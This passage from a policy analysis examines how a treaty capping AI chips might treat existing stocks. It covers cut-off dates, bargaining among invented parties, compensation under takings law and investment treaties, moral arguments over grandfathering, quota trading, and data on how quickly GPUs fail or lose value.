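An earlier cutoff date would have reduced everyone's exemption, but it would have reduced the Chinese companies' exemption by less than the hyperscalers', raising the Chinese share of the exempt stock from just under 6% to about 13%. China would therefore have reason to ask for an early date, and the American companies for a late one, unless Chinese chip imports rise sharply. China's domestic production is unlikely to close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

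Current spending adds to the Americans' interest in delay. Chen (2026) reports in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Epoch AI puts capital spending for the whole of 2025 at about $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. Only part of this money buys chips. Nvidia received 26.8 cents of each dollar the cloud operators spent in the June quarter, down from a peak of 33.2 cents, and the rest went to other suppliers' chips, buildings and equipment.

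Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count chips on order in the baseline. By August 2026, the large technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory, including $811 billion from Google, according to *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026). Google accounts for about 40% of those commitments, compared with 25% of the existing stock. Its share of all orders is lower than 40%, because the total leaves out some of the world's buyers. Including orders in the baseline would probably still favour Google, while excluding them would leave it with contracts for hardware it might not be allowed to keep.

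China's planned capacity is harder to compare with the chips it already has. Since 2022 it has been building a national network of data-centre hubs under its Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which places much of the new capacity in western provinces with cheap power and land. The Federal Reserve omits China from its chart of planned AI clusters up to 2030 because it lacks information. Other governments would therefore struggle to judge in advance how much a later cut-off date would add to China's exemption.

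Almost any cut-off date in the next few years would come too early for regions that have only begun to plan. Europe 2031 describes a scenario in which Europe triples its share of global AI compute to 15% by 2031. Even if Europe had decided on this in 2026, most of the new capacity would come online only in 2030 and 2031, because large data centres take years to build. A treaty with a cut-off date in 2027 would record Europe's share at close to its present 5%.

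## Theory: bargaining, compensation and barriers to entry

A state that expects to lose from a baseline can stay out of the treaty. Under the participation condition in bargaining theory, a party signs only if it expects to do at least as well with the agreement as without it. With a chip limit, each party weighs the chips it would give up against the danger the agreement would remove.

In the invented four-party example, A holds 75 units of a world stock of 100. Suppose A values the reduction in risk as highly as 20 units of chips. It will then give up at most 20 units, which leaves it with at least 55. A flat limit of 10 units would take away 65, so A refuses. If the treaty exempts 45 of A's existing units from that limit, A keeps 55 (the 45 plus the 10 allowed) and is just willing to sign. The participation condition therefore supports a partial exemption here, but not a full one.

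Gan applies the same condition to a pause agreed between two countries. In the worked example, each country's payoff is 1.0 if both race and 2.5 if both pause, a gain of 1.5. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from lower catastrophe risk and the rest from saved development costs. Monitoring takes up about 0.86 of the gain at the start of the pause, which leaves about 0.64 for any other concession.

Even that overstates what a country could afford to give up. A concession makes compliance less attractive compared with cheating, so deterring a cheat takes more monitoring, which costs more. With Gan's numbers, the agreement can work only if

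2.25 × ln(2.2 / *g*) ≤ *g*,

where *g* is a country's gain from cooperating before it pays for monitoring. The 2.2 is its gain from a secret advance that the rival fails to answer, and the 2.25 reflects the cost of monitoring and a 12-month window in which to respond. The condition holds at *g* = 1.5 but fails below about 1.26. A country could therefore concede only about 0.24, or a sixth of its gain, before the agreement broke down. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the example shows how the pressures interact but not how many chips a real government would surrender.

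Theoretical models of AI agreements tend to assume away the dispute over existing chips. Gan gives each country the same share of control under cooperation as in a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines how security features in chips could support treaties, assumes that good-faith cooperation preserves the current rough balance of power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also considers just two states, each of which either races or pauses. Preserving the balance between two leaders is close to fully exempting their existing chips, and a two-party model leaves out the latecomers who would object to that exemption.

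### Latecomers can refuse too

A latecomer that stays outside the treaty can keep building, so its present stock understates what it would give up by signing. The table adds invented figures for what each party expects to hold outside the treaty, with the simplifying assumption that A would only replace its worn-out chips.

| Party | Stock at the cut-off date | Expected stock outside the treaty | Value of lower risk, in units | Smallest stock it would accept |
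|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 20 | 55 |
| B | 15 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| D | 2 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| World | 100 | 119 | 29 | 90 |

If the treaty holds the world at 100 units, some division of them satisfies everyone, with 10 units to spare. A freeze that fully exempts existing chips leaves C with 8 units and D with 2, so both refuse. A refuses an equal split of 25 units each.

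There may also be no acceptable division. If A expected its stock to grow to 100 units outside the treaty, it would insist on 80, and the four minimums would add up to 115. This is probably closer to reality, since the largest owners are buying chips very quickly and would lose their future growth under a freeze, even if they kept every chip they have.

A treaty can, however, change what the parties expect to have outside it. In a defence of its draft agreement, MIRI's technical governance team proposes penalising states that stay out and rewarding those that join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have some of their costs paid. Non-members would face the draft's export restrictions and possibly import bans on their AI services. If such measures cut D's expected stock outside the treaty from 12 units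 to 3, D would accept as little as 1 unit, and a full exemption would no longer drive it away. D's bargaining power therefore comes largely from its ability to get chips outside the treaty.

Some states with modest stocks have much more power than D. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, could undermine the coalition by letting the company keep selling lithography machines to outsiders. Taiwan could do the same with finished chips. The MIRI team lists both among the countries that must take part. Either could demand a quota far larger than its existing stock would justify, or some other concession, in return for its consent.

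Small countries without such leverage may still hesitate to join, because monitoring costs a lot relative to the size of their economies. The MIRI team expects the United States and China to pay most of that cost early on. This would make joining cheaper for latecomers, but it would not settle how chips are allocated.

### Paying owners for their chips

A's government could also offer to pay the owners. In the United States, it would probably have to pay for an outright seizure, because the Takings Clause requires compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) confirmed that the clause protects movable goods as well as land. A federal programme had required raisin growers to set aside 47% of their crop in one year and 30% in the next, with no guaranteed payment. The Court ruled for the Horne family, whom the government had fined for refusing. It also rejected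 the argument that growers could fairly be required to give up part of their crop in exchange for permission to sell the rest. A government that licensed most of a company's chips on condition that the company surrender the others would face the same objection.

Restrictions on use are legally safer than confiscation. The Court observed that owners of movable property can expect new regulation to make it worthless, but do not expect the government to take it away. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) describes the usual test in a discussion of trade secrets. Courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable investment expectations, and whether it resembles a classic seizure. A rule that wipes out all economic value may automatically be a taking, though judges have disagreed about whether this applies beyond land. A ban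 on large training runs still lets owners serve customers with existing models, so the MIRI draft's limits on use would probably cost taxpayers much less than confiscation.

A treaty might instead order owners to destroy surplus chips. The nearest recent cases concern bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire rapidly. A 2018 federal rule gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a court rejected a claim for compensation, reasoning that an existing ban on machine guns had always limited the owners' title. The Supreme Court later struck down the rule because bump stocks are not machine guns. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), a manufacturer sought compensation for more than 85,000 destroyed devices. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims allowed the claim to proceed but has not decided whether the government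 must pay.

No comparable ban applies to AI chips in the United States, so the 2021 reasoning would not help a government that wanted to seize them today. It might help with chips bought in the future if Congress first passed a law making new chips subject to surrender under a later treaty. But the case law is unsettled. The legal blog inversecondemnation (2026) lists bump-stock decisions on both sides, including a federal district court's ruling that a state's ban was not a taking. Merrill, in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"*, argues that the Constitution requires payment when the government takes property to use as a component of a project. On that reading, owners would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government moved their chips into a public research cloud than if it scrapped them.

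Musser also notes that governments have more freedom in emergencies and when they regulate to protect public health. A government trying to prevent an AI catastrophe would surely make both arguments, but it would have to persuade a court. Exempting existing chips avoids that litigation. When Congress banned machine guns in 1986, it exempted those that people already lawfully owned, and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims says it did so partly to avoid a large compensation bill. AI companies' shareholders can make a similar argument for compensation, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), another legal blog, has already invoked the Takings Clause against a proposal to expropriate their stock.

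### A rough buy-out bill

When the government takes property, American courts normally set compensation at its market value. The five largest hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying them all would cost roughly $440 billion. If age had halved the chips' value, the cost would be $220 billion. The higher figure equals about seven months of the five largest cloud operators' spending on property and equipment at the mid-2026 rate.

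This estimate applies one price to very different chips and leaves out buildings, power equipment and lost income. It would also go out of date quickly. If the companies' stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's did in the year to autumn 2026, the bill at the same price would exceed $1.1 trillion.

The treaty would change the price of existing chips, since a ban on large training runs would reduce demand for them and a production cap would make them scarcer. Courts faced this problem in wartime. Justia's *Just Compensation* recounts that the Supreme Court limited owners of cured pork and black pepper to the government's ceiling price, though they wanted more. Musser recommends that AI laws include a procedure for compensation claims. The Supreme Court accepted a pesticide law that sent disputes over value to arbitration, while a federal appeals court struck down a tobacco disclosure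 law that offered no compensation.

Compensating domestic companies does not necessarily make their state willing to sign. If Washington pays American companies for their chips, the companies may drop their objections, but the country has still lost the chips. Compensation for the country would have to come from abroad. In the four-party example, A loses 65 units under a flat limit, and lower risk makes up for 20 of them. The other parties would have to pay for the remaining 45. If a unit stood for 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, those 45 units would cost about $280 billion at the mid-2025 price. Few latecomers could contribute much to that, and most would rather spend the money on their own chips.

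### Chips in foreign data centres

Investment treaties would add to the cost of compensation, because they let foreign investors claim it from the state that hosts their property. An American company could not use one against the United States, but might use one against a Gulf or Asian country that seized its data centre. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2026), a study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Cooley, concludes that data centres abroad would count as investments under most such treaties. Owners could expect compensation at fair market value if a state seized their data centre or unfairly destroyed its value through regulation.

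Host states would have defences. They may regulate in the public interest if they act proportionately, in good faith and without discrimination. Many treaties also contain exceptions for national security, though tribunals have generally read exceptions narrowly. A plea of necessity is even harder to establish, because the state must show that it had no other way to protect an essential interest. Technology companies have brought few cases, with mixed results, but the sums can be large. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, has threatened an $8 billion claim against the Netherlands over an emergency order that the Dutch government justified on security grounds. Governments sometimes pay to avoid a dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *Turning up the Heat on Tech Investors* cites the £100 million that Britain paid the Chinese company CGN when excluding it from the Sizewell nuclear project.

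The same treaties could make an exemption harder to end. According to BIICL, almost 95% of them require "fair and equitable treatment", which tribunals often interpret as protecting an investor's legitimate expectations. A company that built a data centre because the host state promised a permanent exemption might demand compensation if the state withdrew it. A published end date would weaken that claim. States negotiating a chip limit could also agree to bar such claims by each other's investors, but investors from countries outside the agreement would keep their rights.

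### Prior possession as a moral claim

Governments may reject terms they consider unfair even when signing would leave them better off. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, recalls that a draft text leaked at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. Developing countries calculated that it would leave rich countries with about twice as many emissions per person as developing countries in 2050, and many were outraged. Philosophers writing about grandfathering, mostly of carbon emissions, ask whether past use can justify such an unequal share.

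Most philosophers have thought that existing holders have no fair claim to an exemption. Bovens quotes Simon Caney's remark that no moral or political philosopher he knew of defended grandfathering, presumably because they assumed it was unjust. On this view, an exemption is at best a concession to parties who would otherwise block an agreement, and Bovens compares it to a deal with the Mafia. Making the concession may be better than having no agreement, even though those parties have no fair claim to it.

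Bovens thinks early users have a limited moral claim. The argument starts from John Locke's account of property, in which people may take land from a commons if they leave "enough and as good" for others and do not waste what they take. Once taking more would harm others, the commons closes and existing users keep their plots, even if the plots are unequal. Bovens argues that countries acquired a claim in a similar way by using the atmosphere while it could still safely absorb their emissions.

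The claim weakens as the harm to others grows. Bovens contrasts the atmosphere with a lake where the authorities stop issuing boat licences to prevent crowding. A newcomer without a licence misses out on a hobby, but a country without emission rights may be unable to escape poverty. Bovens also borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a drought dries up every well but one. The owner has no right to charge whatever people will pay, at least if the well survived by luck. An owner whose effort kept the well working has a stronger claim, but it weakens as later generations inherit the well. Fixing national shares at historical levels, which might give the United States 100 times as much per person as India, would border on "moral madness". Bovens favours shares that start unequal and steadily converge, with richer countries providing money and technology.

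For AI chips, the nearest thing to a commons is the amount of computing the world can run without serious danger. On Bovens's account, anything taken beyond that amount creates no claim, even if the buyers did not know they had passed it. This could exclude most existing chips. If the world passed the safe amount two years before the treaty's cut-off date, and the number of chips grew at the rate seen since 2022, the claim would cover only about 9% of them. The condition of leaving enough for others also counts against incumbents, since export controls stopped some latecomers from buying chips they could have paid for. Because good stewardship matters less with time, the argument gives little support to a permanent replacement right.

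Much then depends on what latecomers would lose. If they could still rent computing capacity and use good models at reasonable prices, they would be more like the would-be boat owner. If a chip limit kept them out of industries that increasingly depend on AI, they would be more like the poor country without emission rights, and Bovens's argument would support faster convergence.

In *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering*, Meyer and Sanklecha (2017) argue that even this qualified Lockean defence fails, but they offer another based on luck. Adjustment costs might also justify an exemption. A company that has signed customers and built products around its chips may lose more from giving up a unit than a newcomer would gain from receiving it. But companies can adjust over time, so this supports a temporary exemption better than a permanent one.

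### When quotas can change hands

If parties can trade their quotas, the initial allocation may have little effect on who ends up using the chips. The economist David Montgomery showed in 1972 that, under certain conditions, permits end up with the same users whoever receives them first. VoxEU links this result to Ronald Coase's argument that, under certain conditions, the initial distribution of property rights does not affect whether bargaining leads to an efficient outcome. In emissions trading, the cap fixes total emissions and trade determines who makes the cuts, according to Resources, the magazine of an environmental research institute.

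Suppose a treaty allows four parties 100 units of chips in total. If party A has *q* units, one more is worth 120 − *q* to it. If the other three have *x* units between them, one more is worth 100 − *x* to them. They trade until another unit is worth the same to both sides, which happens when A has 60, the others have 40 and the price is 60. If A starts with 75 units, it sells 15 and receives 900. If the treaty splits the quotas equally, A starts with 25, buys 35 and pays 2,100. A is 3,000 better off starting with 75 units than with 25, but it ends up with 60 in both cases.

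If the final allocation of AI chips did not depend on who held them first, as theory predicts for tradable emission permits under certain conditions, negotiators could use exemptions to win over incumbents without shutting latecomers out. But Hahn and Stavins, in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, list several reasons why this independence may fail, including transaction costs, market power and allocations that depend on what the holder does later. They find support for it in some emission markets but not in others.

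A holder large enough to move the price will not trade as a small one would. Robert Hahn analysed this kind of market power in 1984. If A starts with 75 units and sells *s* of them, the price falls to 75 − *s*. Each further sale lowers the price of all the units A sells, so it adds only 75 − 2*s* to A's revenue, while keeping that unit is worth 45 + *s* to A. The two are equal at *s* = 10, so A sells 10 units instead of 15, and the price is 65 instead of 60. If A starts with only 25 units, it buys fewer units than it otherwise would, to keep the price down.

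| A's initial quota | A's final stock if no party can move the price | A's final stock if A can move the price | A's final stock if trade is banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 25 | 60 | about 48 | 25 |

In Hahn's model, market power does harm unless the large holder starts with the amount it would have held after competitive trade. AI chips raise a further problem because the buyers may be the seller's competitors. Suppose each unit A sells also costs it 30 in lost business. Keeping a unit is then worth 75 + *s*, at least as much as the revenue from selling it, so A sells nothing and the initial allocation becomes the final one, even though trade is legal.

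Credit is another obstacle for newcomers. A textbook market assumes that a newcomer with a good plan can borrow enough to buy a quota. Under that assumption, a free quota gives an incumbent no advantage at the margin, because using it means giving up the money from selling it. In the example, 10 more units would cost D 600 before it earned anything from them. If lenders would finance only 3, D would end up with 5 units, however well it could have used the rest. A real newcomer would need about $54 billion, at the mid-2025 price, to buy enough H100s to match OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, and it would have to buy the quotas as well. An incumbent with exempt chips would already have quotas, which it could pledge as security for loans.

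A ban on trade is the simplest case, because each party keeps the allocation the treaty gives it. Governments might want a ban for security reasons, since a seller cannot be sure what a rival will do with more computing capacity.

Companies in the same country probably fall between the competitive market and Hahn's large seller. The five biggest owners have most of the chips, but none has a monopoly. They already rent capacity to direct competitors, as Google and Amazon do to Anthropic. This is good evidence that competition does not always stop owners from selling. However, they are renting it out while the supply of chips is growing quickly, and a fixed limit would stop that growth.

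Between states, it seems more realistic to assume that the right to hold chips cannot be traded. The United States has restricted chip exports to China for years, so it would be surprising if it sold China the right to hold more. Allies might trade among themselves, but a latecomer without a friendly seller would keep roughly what the treaty gave it. An exemption for existing chips would then determine who uses them as well as who profits from them, for as long as it lasted.

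### Whether fewer developers are safer

Some conditions that keep latecomers out may also make an agreement easier to police. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, means inspectors need cooperation from fewer governments. If so, entrenchment could be a benefit, at least while the agreement's purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

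In Gan's model, equal computing capacity cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4, so deterring a secret advance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Cooperation in the baseline example requires a response window of at least 6.9 months, so giving the follower as many chips as the leader would make the agreement unworkable from the first day.

That result depends on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower overtakes a leader that pauses for 36 months, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. Gan acknowledges that the follower's secret advance would not be decisive if only the final milestone mattered. Gan also assumes that the follower can use its chips in secret. An equal distribution would be less dangerous if inspectors could reliably see what every large cluster was doing.

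The main reply is that a small group of developers would hold great power. A government or company with one of the few frontier systems could use it against rivals or its own public, and regulators might come to depend on the companies they are meant to control. Concentration could also make an agreement less stable. In Gan's example, deterring a secret advance takes about 80% more monitoring when the value of sole control over AI doubles. If having fewer competitors makes sole control more valuable, that would offset some of the safety gained from having fewer developers to watch.

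Having fewer sites and fewer independent training projects helps inspectors whoever owns the chips, so the argument for fewer developers is not a reason to favour the current owners. Several countries could share a monitored data centre, much as the MIRI team proposes to give members access to the coalition's clusters. A treaty could also set up auctions for a few fixed-term training licences, which would keep the number of developers low without reserving places for incumbents.

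## Hardware records: how fast existing chips lose their value

An exemption for particular chips ends when their owner retires them, unless the treaty lets the owner replace them. If chips last only a few years, exempting them is a small concession, and latecomers could wait for the incumbents' stocks to run down. Whether that would happen depends on why chips leave service.

A chip can lose its value by breaking or by becoming economically obsolete, which means it still works but a newer chip would earn more in the same space. Companies also give each chip an accounting life, the number of years over which they spread its purchase cost, but the chip can keep running after that. Zeoli (2026) estimates in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes, physically last seven to nine years. Companies assume about six years in their accounts, and pessimistic investors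 say three.

### How often chips break

The most widely quoted failure figure comes from Meta's training of Llama 3. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and faulty GPU memory another 72. Together, those make about 9 interruptions a year for every 100 chips, though people often repeat the figure as a 9% failure rate. Zeoli points out that most memory errors need only an automatic repair and a restart.

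Records from Delta, a research cluster at the University of Illinois, show that error counts are a poor guide to how many chips die. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) searched 855 days of system logs and found 63,253 errors on 848 GPUs, about 60% of them from a single faulty GPU. Zeoli reports that Delta's operators physically replaced only six cards, or well under 1% of the chips a year.

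| System | Chips and period | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 training | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Stoppages due to GPUs or their memory | About 9 per 100 chips a year |
| Delta | 448 A100s, 895 days | Cards replaced | 0.36% a year |
| Delta | 608 H100s, 146 days | Cards replaced | 0.82% a year |
| Oak Ridge | 27,756 V100s, 5.5 years | Chips with a double-bit memory error | 0.4% over the whole period |
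| Titan | 18,688 GPUs, 2012–2019 | Average time to failure | 2.8 years |

Delta's chips were used fairly lightly. Cui and colleagues report average utilisation of about 51% for the A100s and 20% for the H100s. The H100 replacement rate is also based on just two cards. Heavier use does not seem to make much difference, however. The V100s at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran at over 80% utilisation. France's Jean Zay supercomputer uses its GPUs 85% to 94% of the time for five to six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

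The main evidence for rapid wear comes from Titan, an older machine at Oak Ridge. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on Titan's record to assume that 30% of the world's computing stock wears out each year. But the GPUs that Oak Ridge installed in 2017 to replace Titan's failed ones lasted much longer, so the original batch may have been unusually poor. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites data from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failures at a rate of 2% to 5% a month. Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor, but repaired hardware goes back into service.

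Failures cause more trouble as clusters grow, because one faulty chip can stop a job that uses thousands. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure about every 30 minutes, or roughly 18 failures a year per 100 chips. Many of these would need only a restart. The replacement figures are the relevant ones for a chip limit, and they suggest that breakage alone would hardly shrink an exempt stock.

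### Why owners retire working chips

Cloud companies eventually retire chips that still work. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. But many chips leave their first data centre much sooner. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical first deployment at about three years, after which owners sell the old chips to make room for newer hardware.

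A chip stays in the world's stock after it is sold. If the exemption passes to the buyer, the second-hand market could help latecomers by letting them buy exempt capacity at a low price. If the exemption lapses on sale, the owner has a reason to keep the chip.

Resale prices of AI chips have fallen steeply. Cao and colleagues collected eBay listings and found that a V100, which cost $10,000 at launch in 2018, sold for about $60 in March 2026, an average decline of about 48% a year. The 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900, or about 27% a year. A used H100 sold for $18,500 in March 2026, compared with a list price of about $32,000 two years earlier.

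Rents have fallen more slowly than resale prices, because a buyer of a used chip pays only for the years of use that remain. Amazon's cloud division charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and six years later the going rate was $1.02 to $1.58, which Zeoli calculates as a decline of about 18% a year.

An old A100 performs as many operations per second as it did when new, and it would count for the same number of H100-equivalents under a treaty. It loses value because newer chips do the same work more cheaply or do work it cannot do. A treaty that slowed the arrival of newer chips would therefore also slow this loss of value.

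Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s and ran it for a year to test what very old chips can still do. On a small model with 8 billion parameters, the V100s produced about 29 tokens (word fragments) a second for each dollar spent on chips, compared with 0.84 for a new system of Nvidia B200s. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the V100s produced 0.20 and the B200s 0.06.

That comparison makes the V100s look better than they are, because their price covers only the chips while the B200 price covers a complete system. The whole V100 cluster would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, and at that price its output per dollar on the larger model drops to about 0.07, almost the same as the B200's. The old chips also need far more electricity. With an average electricity supply, second-hand systems can cause about four times the carbon emissions per token on the small model and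 over 40 times on the large one. Ageing exempt chips would therefore remain useful for serving small models after they had stopped being competitive at the frontier.

Electricity costs alone would rarely force an owner to switch off a chip of middling age. Zeoli puts the running cost of an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which only $0.05 is for power and the rest is for data centre space. Its rental price would have to fall by another 61% to 75% before running it became unprofitable. Owners usually replace such a chip because a newer one would earn more in the same space.

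### The dispute over accounting lives

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, accused large technology companies of overstating how long their chips last. Assuming a longer life spreads the cost of a chip over more years, which raises reported profit in the early years. Burry estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry argued that this makes older ones obsolete well before the companies assume.

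Companies have both raised and lowered their estimates of how long servers last. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from five to six years at the start of 2024. A year later it went back to five for some of them, citing faster technology development, especially in AI. It also retired some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Microsoft and Alphabet have lengthened the assumed lives of some servers to between four and six years, and in July 2026 Microsoft extended the lifespans of its data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

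Several writers have since disagreed with Burry. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the assumed lives are unreasonable and sees more serious problems elsewhere in the accounting rules. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, cites data from the research firm Silicon Data showing that rents for some older chips have risen. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

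High rents are good evidence that old chips are still useful, but they do not show whether owners are depreciating them at the right rate. Burry's thesis allows for older chips to keep some commercial value. Rajgopal (2026) similarly argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip may still work even though its owner has depreciated it too slowly, and that replacing a chip quickly does not prove it had lost its value. For a treaty, a chip's usefulness to its owner matters more than its book value.

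Negotiators should avoid tying an exemption to a chip's accounting life. Companies choose that number themselves, within limits auditors accept, and such an exemption would give them a strong reason to choose a longer one.

The dispute does affect estimates of how much an owner would lose if its exemption ended early. Zeoli calculates the earnings of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year and $17,800 in its second, so it paid for itself in about 17 months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) likewise finds that a new data centre typically recovers its cost within a few quarters. But early H100 buyers could charge unusually high rents. At the $2.35 an hour that Zeoli uses for later years, the same chip would earn about $12,000 a year and take more than three years to pay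 for itself. Owners who bought shortly before the cut-off date would therefore have the best case for a longer exemption.

### How fast an exempt stock would shrink

If A, the largest of the four invented parties, starts with 75 exempt units and retires 20% of those remaining each year, it has 75 × 0.8³, or about 38, left after three years and 75 × 0.8⁵, or about 25, after five. If every party also keeps the 10 new units that the treaty allows, A's share of the world's stock falls from 61% to 48% in five years. D, the latecomer, holds about 11 units for most of that time, so A's lead over D shrinks from 73 units to 24.

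The 20% rate is an assumption, and the real rate may not be constant, because owners tend to retire chips at a certain age. The stock has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that pace most chips would be less than a year old at any cut-off date. If every chip were retired at six years old, A would lose very little at first.

| Assumption about retirement | A's exempt units after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
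|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, slightly above the Delta replacement rates | 73 | 71 | 68 |
| 20% a year | 38 | 25 | 8 |
| 30% a year, the rate in *GATE* | 26 | 13 | 2 |
| Every chip retires at six years old | 71 | 46 | 0 |
| Every chip retires at nine years old | 75 | 73 | 0 |

If chips are retired at six years old, A still has nearly all its exempt units after three years, then loses the last 46 in the sixth year. This would be politically awkward because latecomers would see almost no progress for several years, and A would have a strong reason to demand an extension just before its stock fell sharply. A rush to buy chips before the cut-off date would make the exempt stock younger and the final drop steeper.

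The age pattern also weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that a latecomer might accept an exemption, and the temporary disadvantage it brings, if it expected steady improvement. Natural retirement doesn't provide that, so negotiators who want it would have to write a sunset clause into the treaty.

### What a replacement right would change

A full right to replace exempted chips would cancel every decline in the table, so the treaty's wording on replacement matters more than any estimate of how long chips last.

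Negotiators could let owners replace broken chips but not obsolete ones. This narrower right would put latecomers at little disadvantage. If 1% of A's chips broke each year and A retired none for other reasons, it would replace fewer than 4 of its 75 units in five years. Negotiators would need a way to verify that the chips were broken, and a rule for warranty repairs in which the manufacturer sends back a different card.

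A right to replace any retired chip would also let incumbents improve their stock, even if the treaty counted in H100-equivalents. The H200 would count the same as its predecessor, the H100, but has more and faster memory. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives hourly rents of $3.28 for the H100 and $4.56 for the H200 in early September 2026, a difference of 39%. If A's 75 units consisted of H100s, it could replace them all with H200s and still hold 75 units, but they would earn as much rent as 104 units of H100s. The count would also leave out gains in energy efficiency.

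### How scarcity keeps old chips in use

All these records come from a market in which owners could buy better chips. A limit on new chips would make old ones scarcer, giving their owners more reason to repair them instead of retiring them. The shortages of 2026 are a mild test of this effect.

Until late 2025, the H100 lost value much as Burry's argument would imply. It rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and by October 2025 one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70. One-year contracts then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, and hourly rents rose 22% in the month to 7 September. 정 attributes that rise to companies that turned to the H100 because they could not get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that its chips were fully utilised in every cloud it served and that supply would remain a constraint at least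 through the company's 2028 fiscal year.

Some evidence suggests that owners also plan to keep chips longer. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, when that design will be nine years old. Nvidia still sells Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, two generations after their introduction. But a few contracts do not establish how much longer the average chip will stay in use, and rents are a more direct measure of demand for old chips than of when owners retire them.

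The market for the newest chips then turned again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in November 2026. *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, repeats The Information's finding that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. Rents fell partly because a new US export control order left more chips on the American market, and partly because higher financing costs and delays in building data centres reduced demand. Burry said that if the reports were true, the fall had only begun.

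Older chips seem to have kept their value better in those weeks. Rents for the H100 and H200 rose in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week's change is weak evidence, because the available measures differ so much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

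The November fall in rents is consistent with the objection about scarcity. Rents dropped when export controls pushed extra chips onto one market, which shows how strongly they respond to supply. A production cap would reduce supply and raise rents, and its effect would last much longer than a temporary shortage. Duprey notes that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems could ease the present shortage and weaken demand for older chips when they arrive. Few of those systems would arrive under a tight cap.

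Scarcity has not kept up the price of every old chip, though. Cao and colleagues paid $215 for a V100 in May 2024 and $170 two months later, and by March 2026 the price had fallen to about $60, even as H100 rents were rising. Nvidia had dropped the V100's generation from its main software platform in August 2025. Ending software support could thus shorten the useful life of exempt chips, but under a treaty a chipmaker might have little reason to end it, and large owners could maintain the software themselves.

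Owners have other ways to make their stocks last longer. Cao and colleagues tested each used GPU before installing it and kept 10% more than they needed as spares. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs and found that it would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to keep running through failures, depending on how quickly the operators could recover. An incumbent could use its older chips as spares, but a latecomer with barely enough chips for one large job would have none to set aside.

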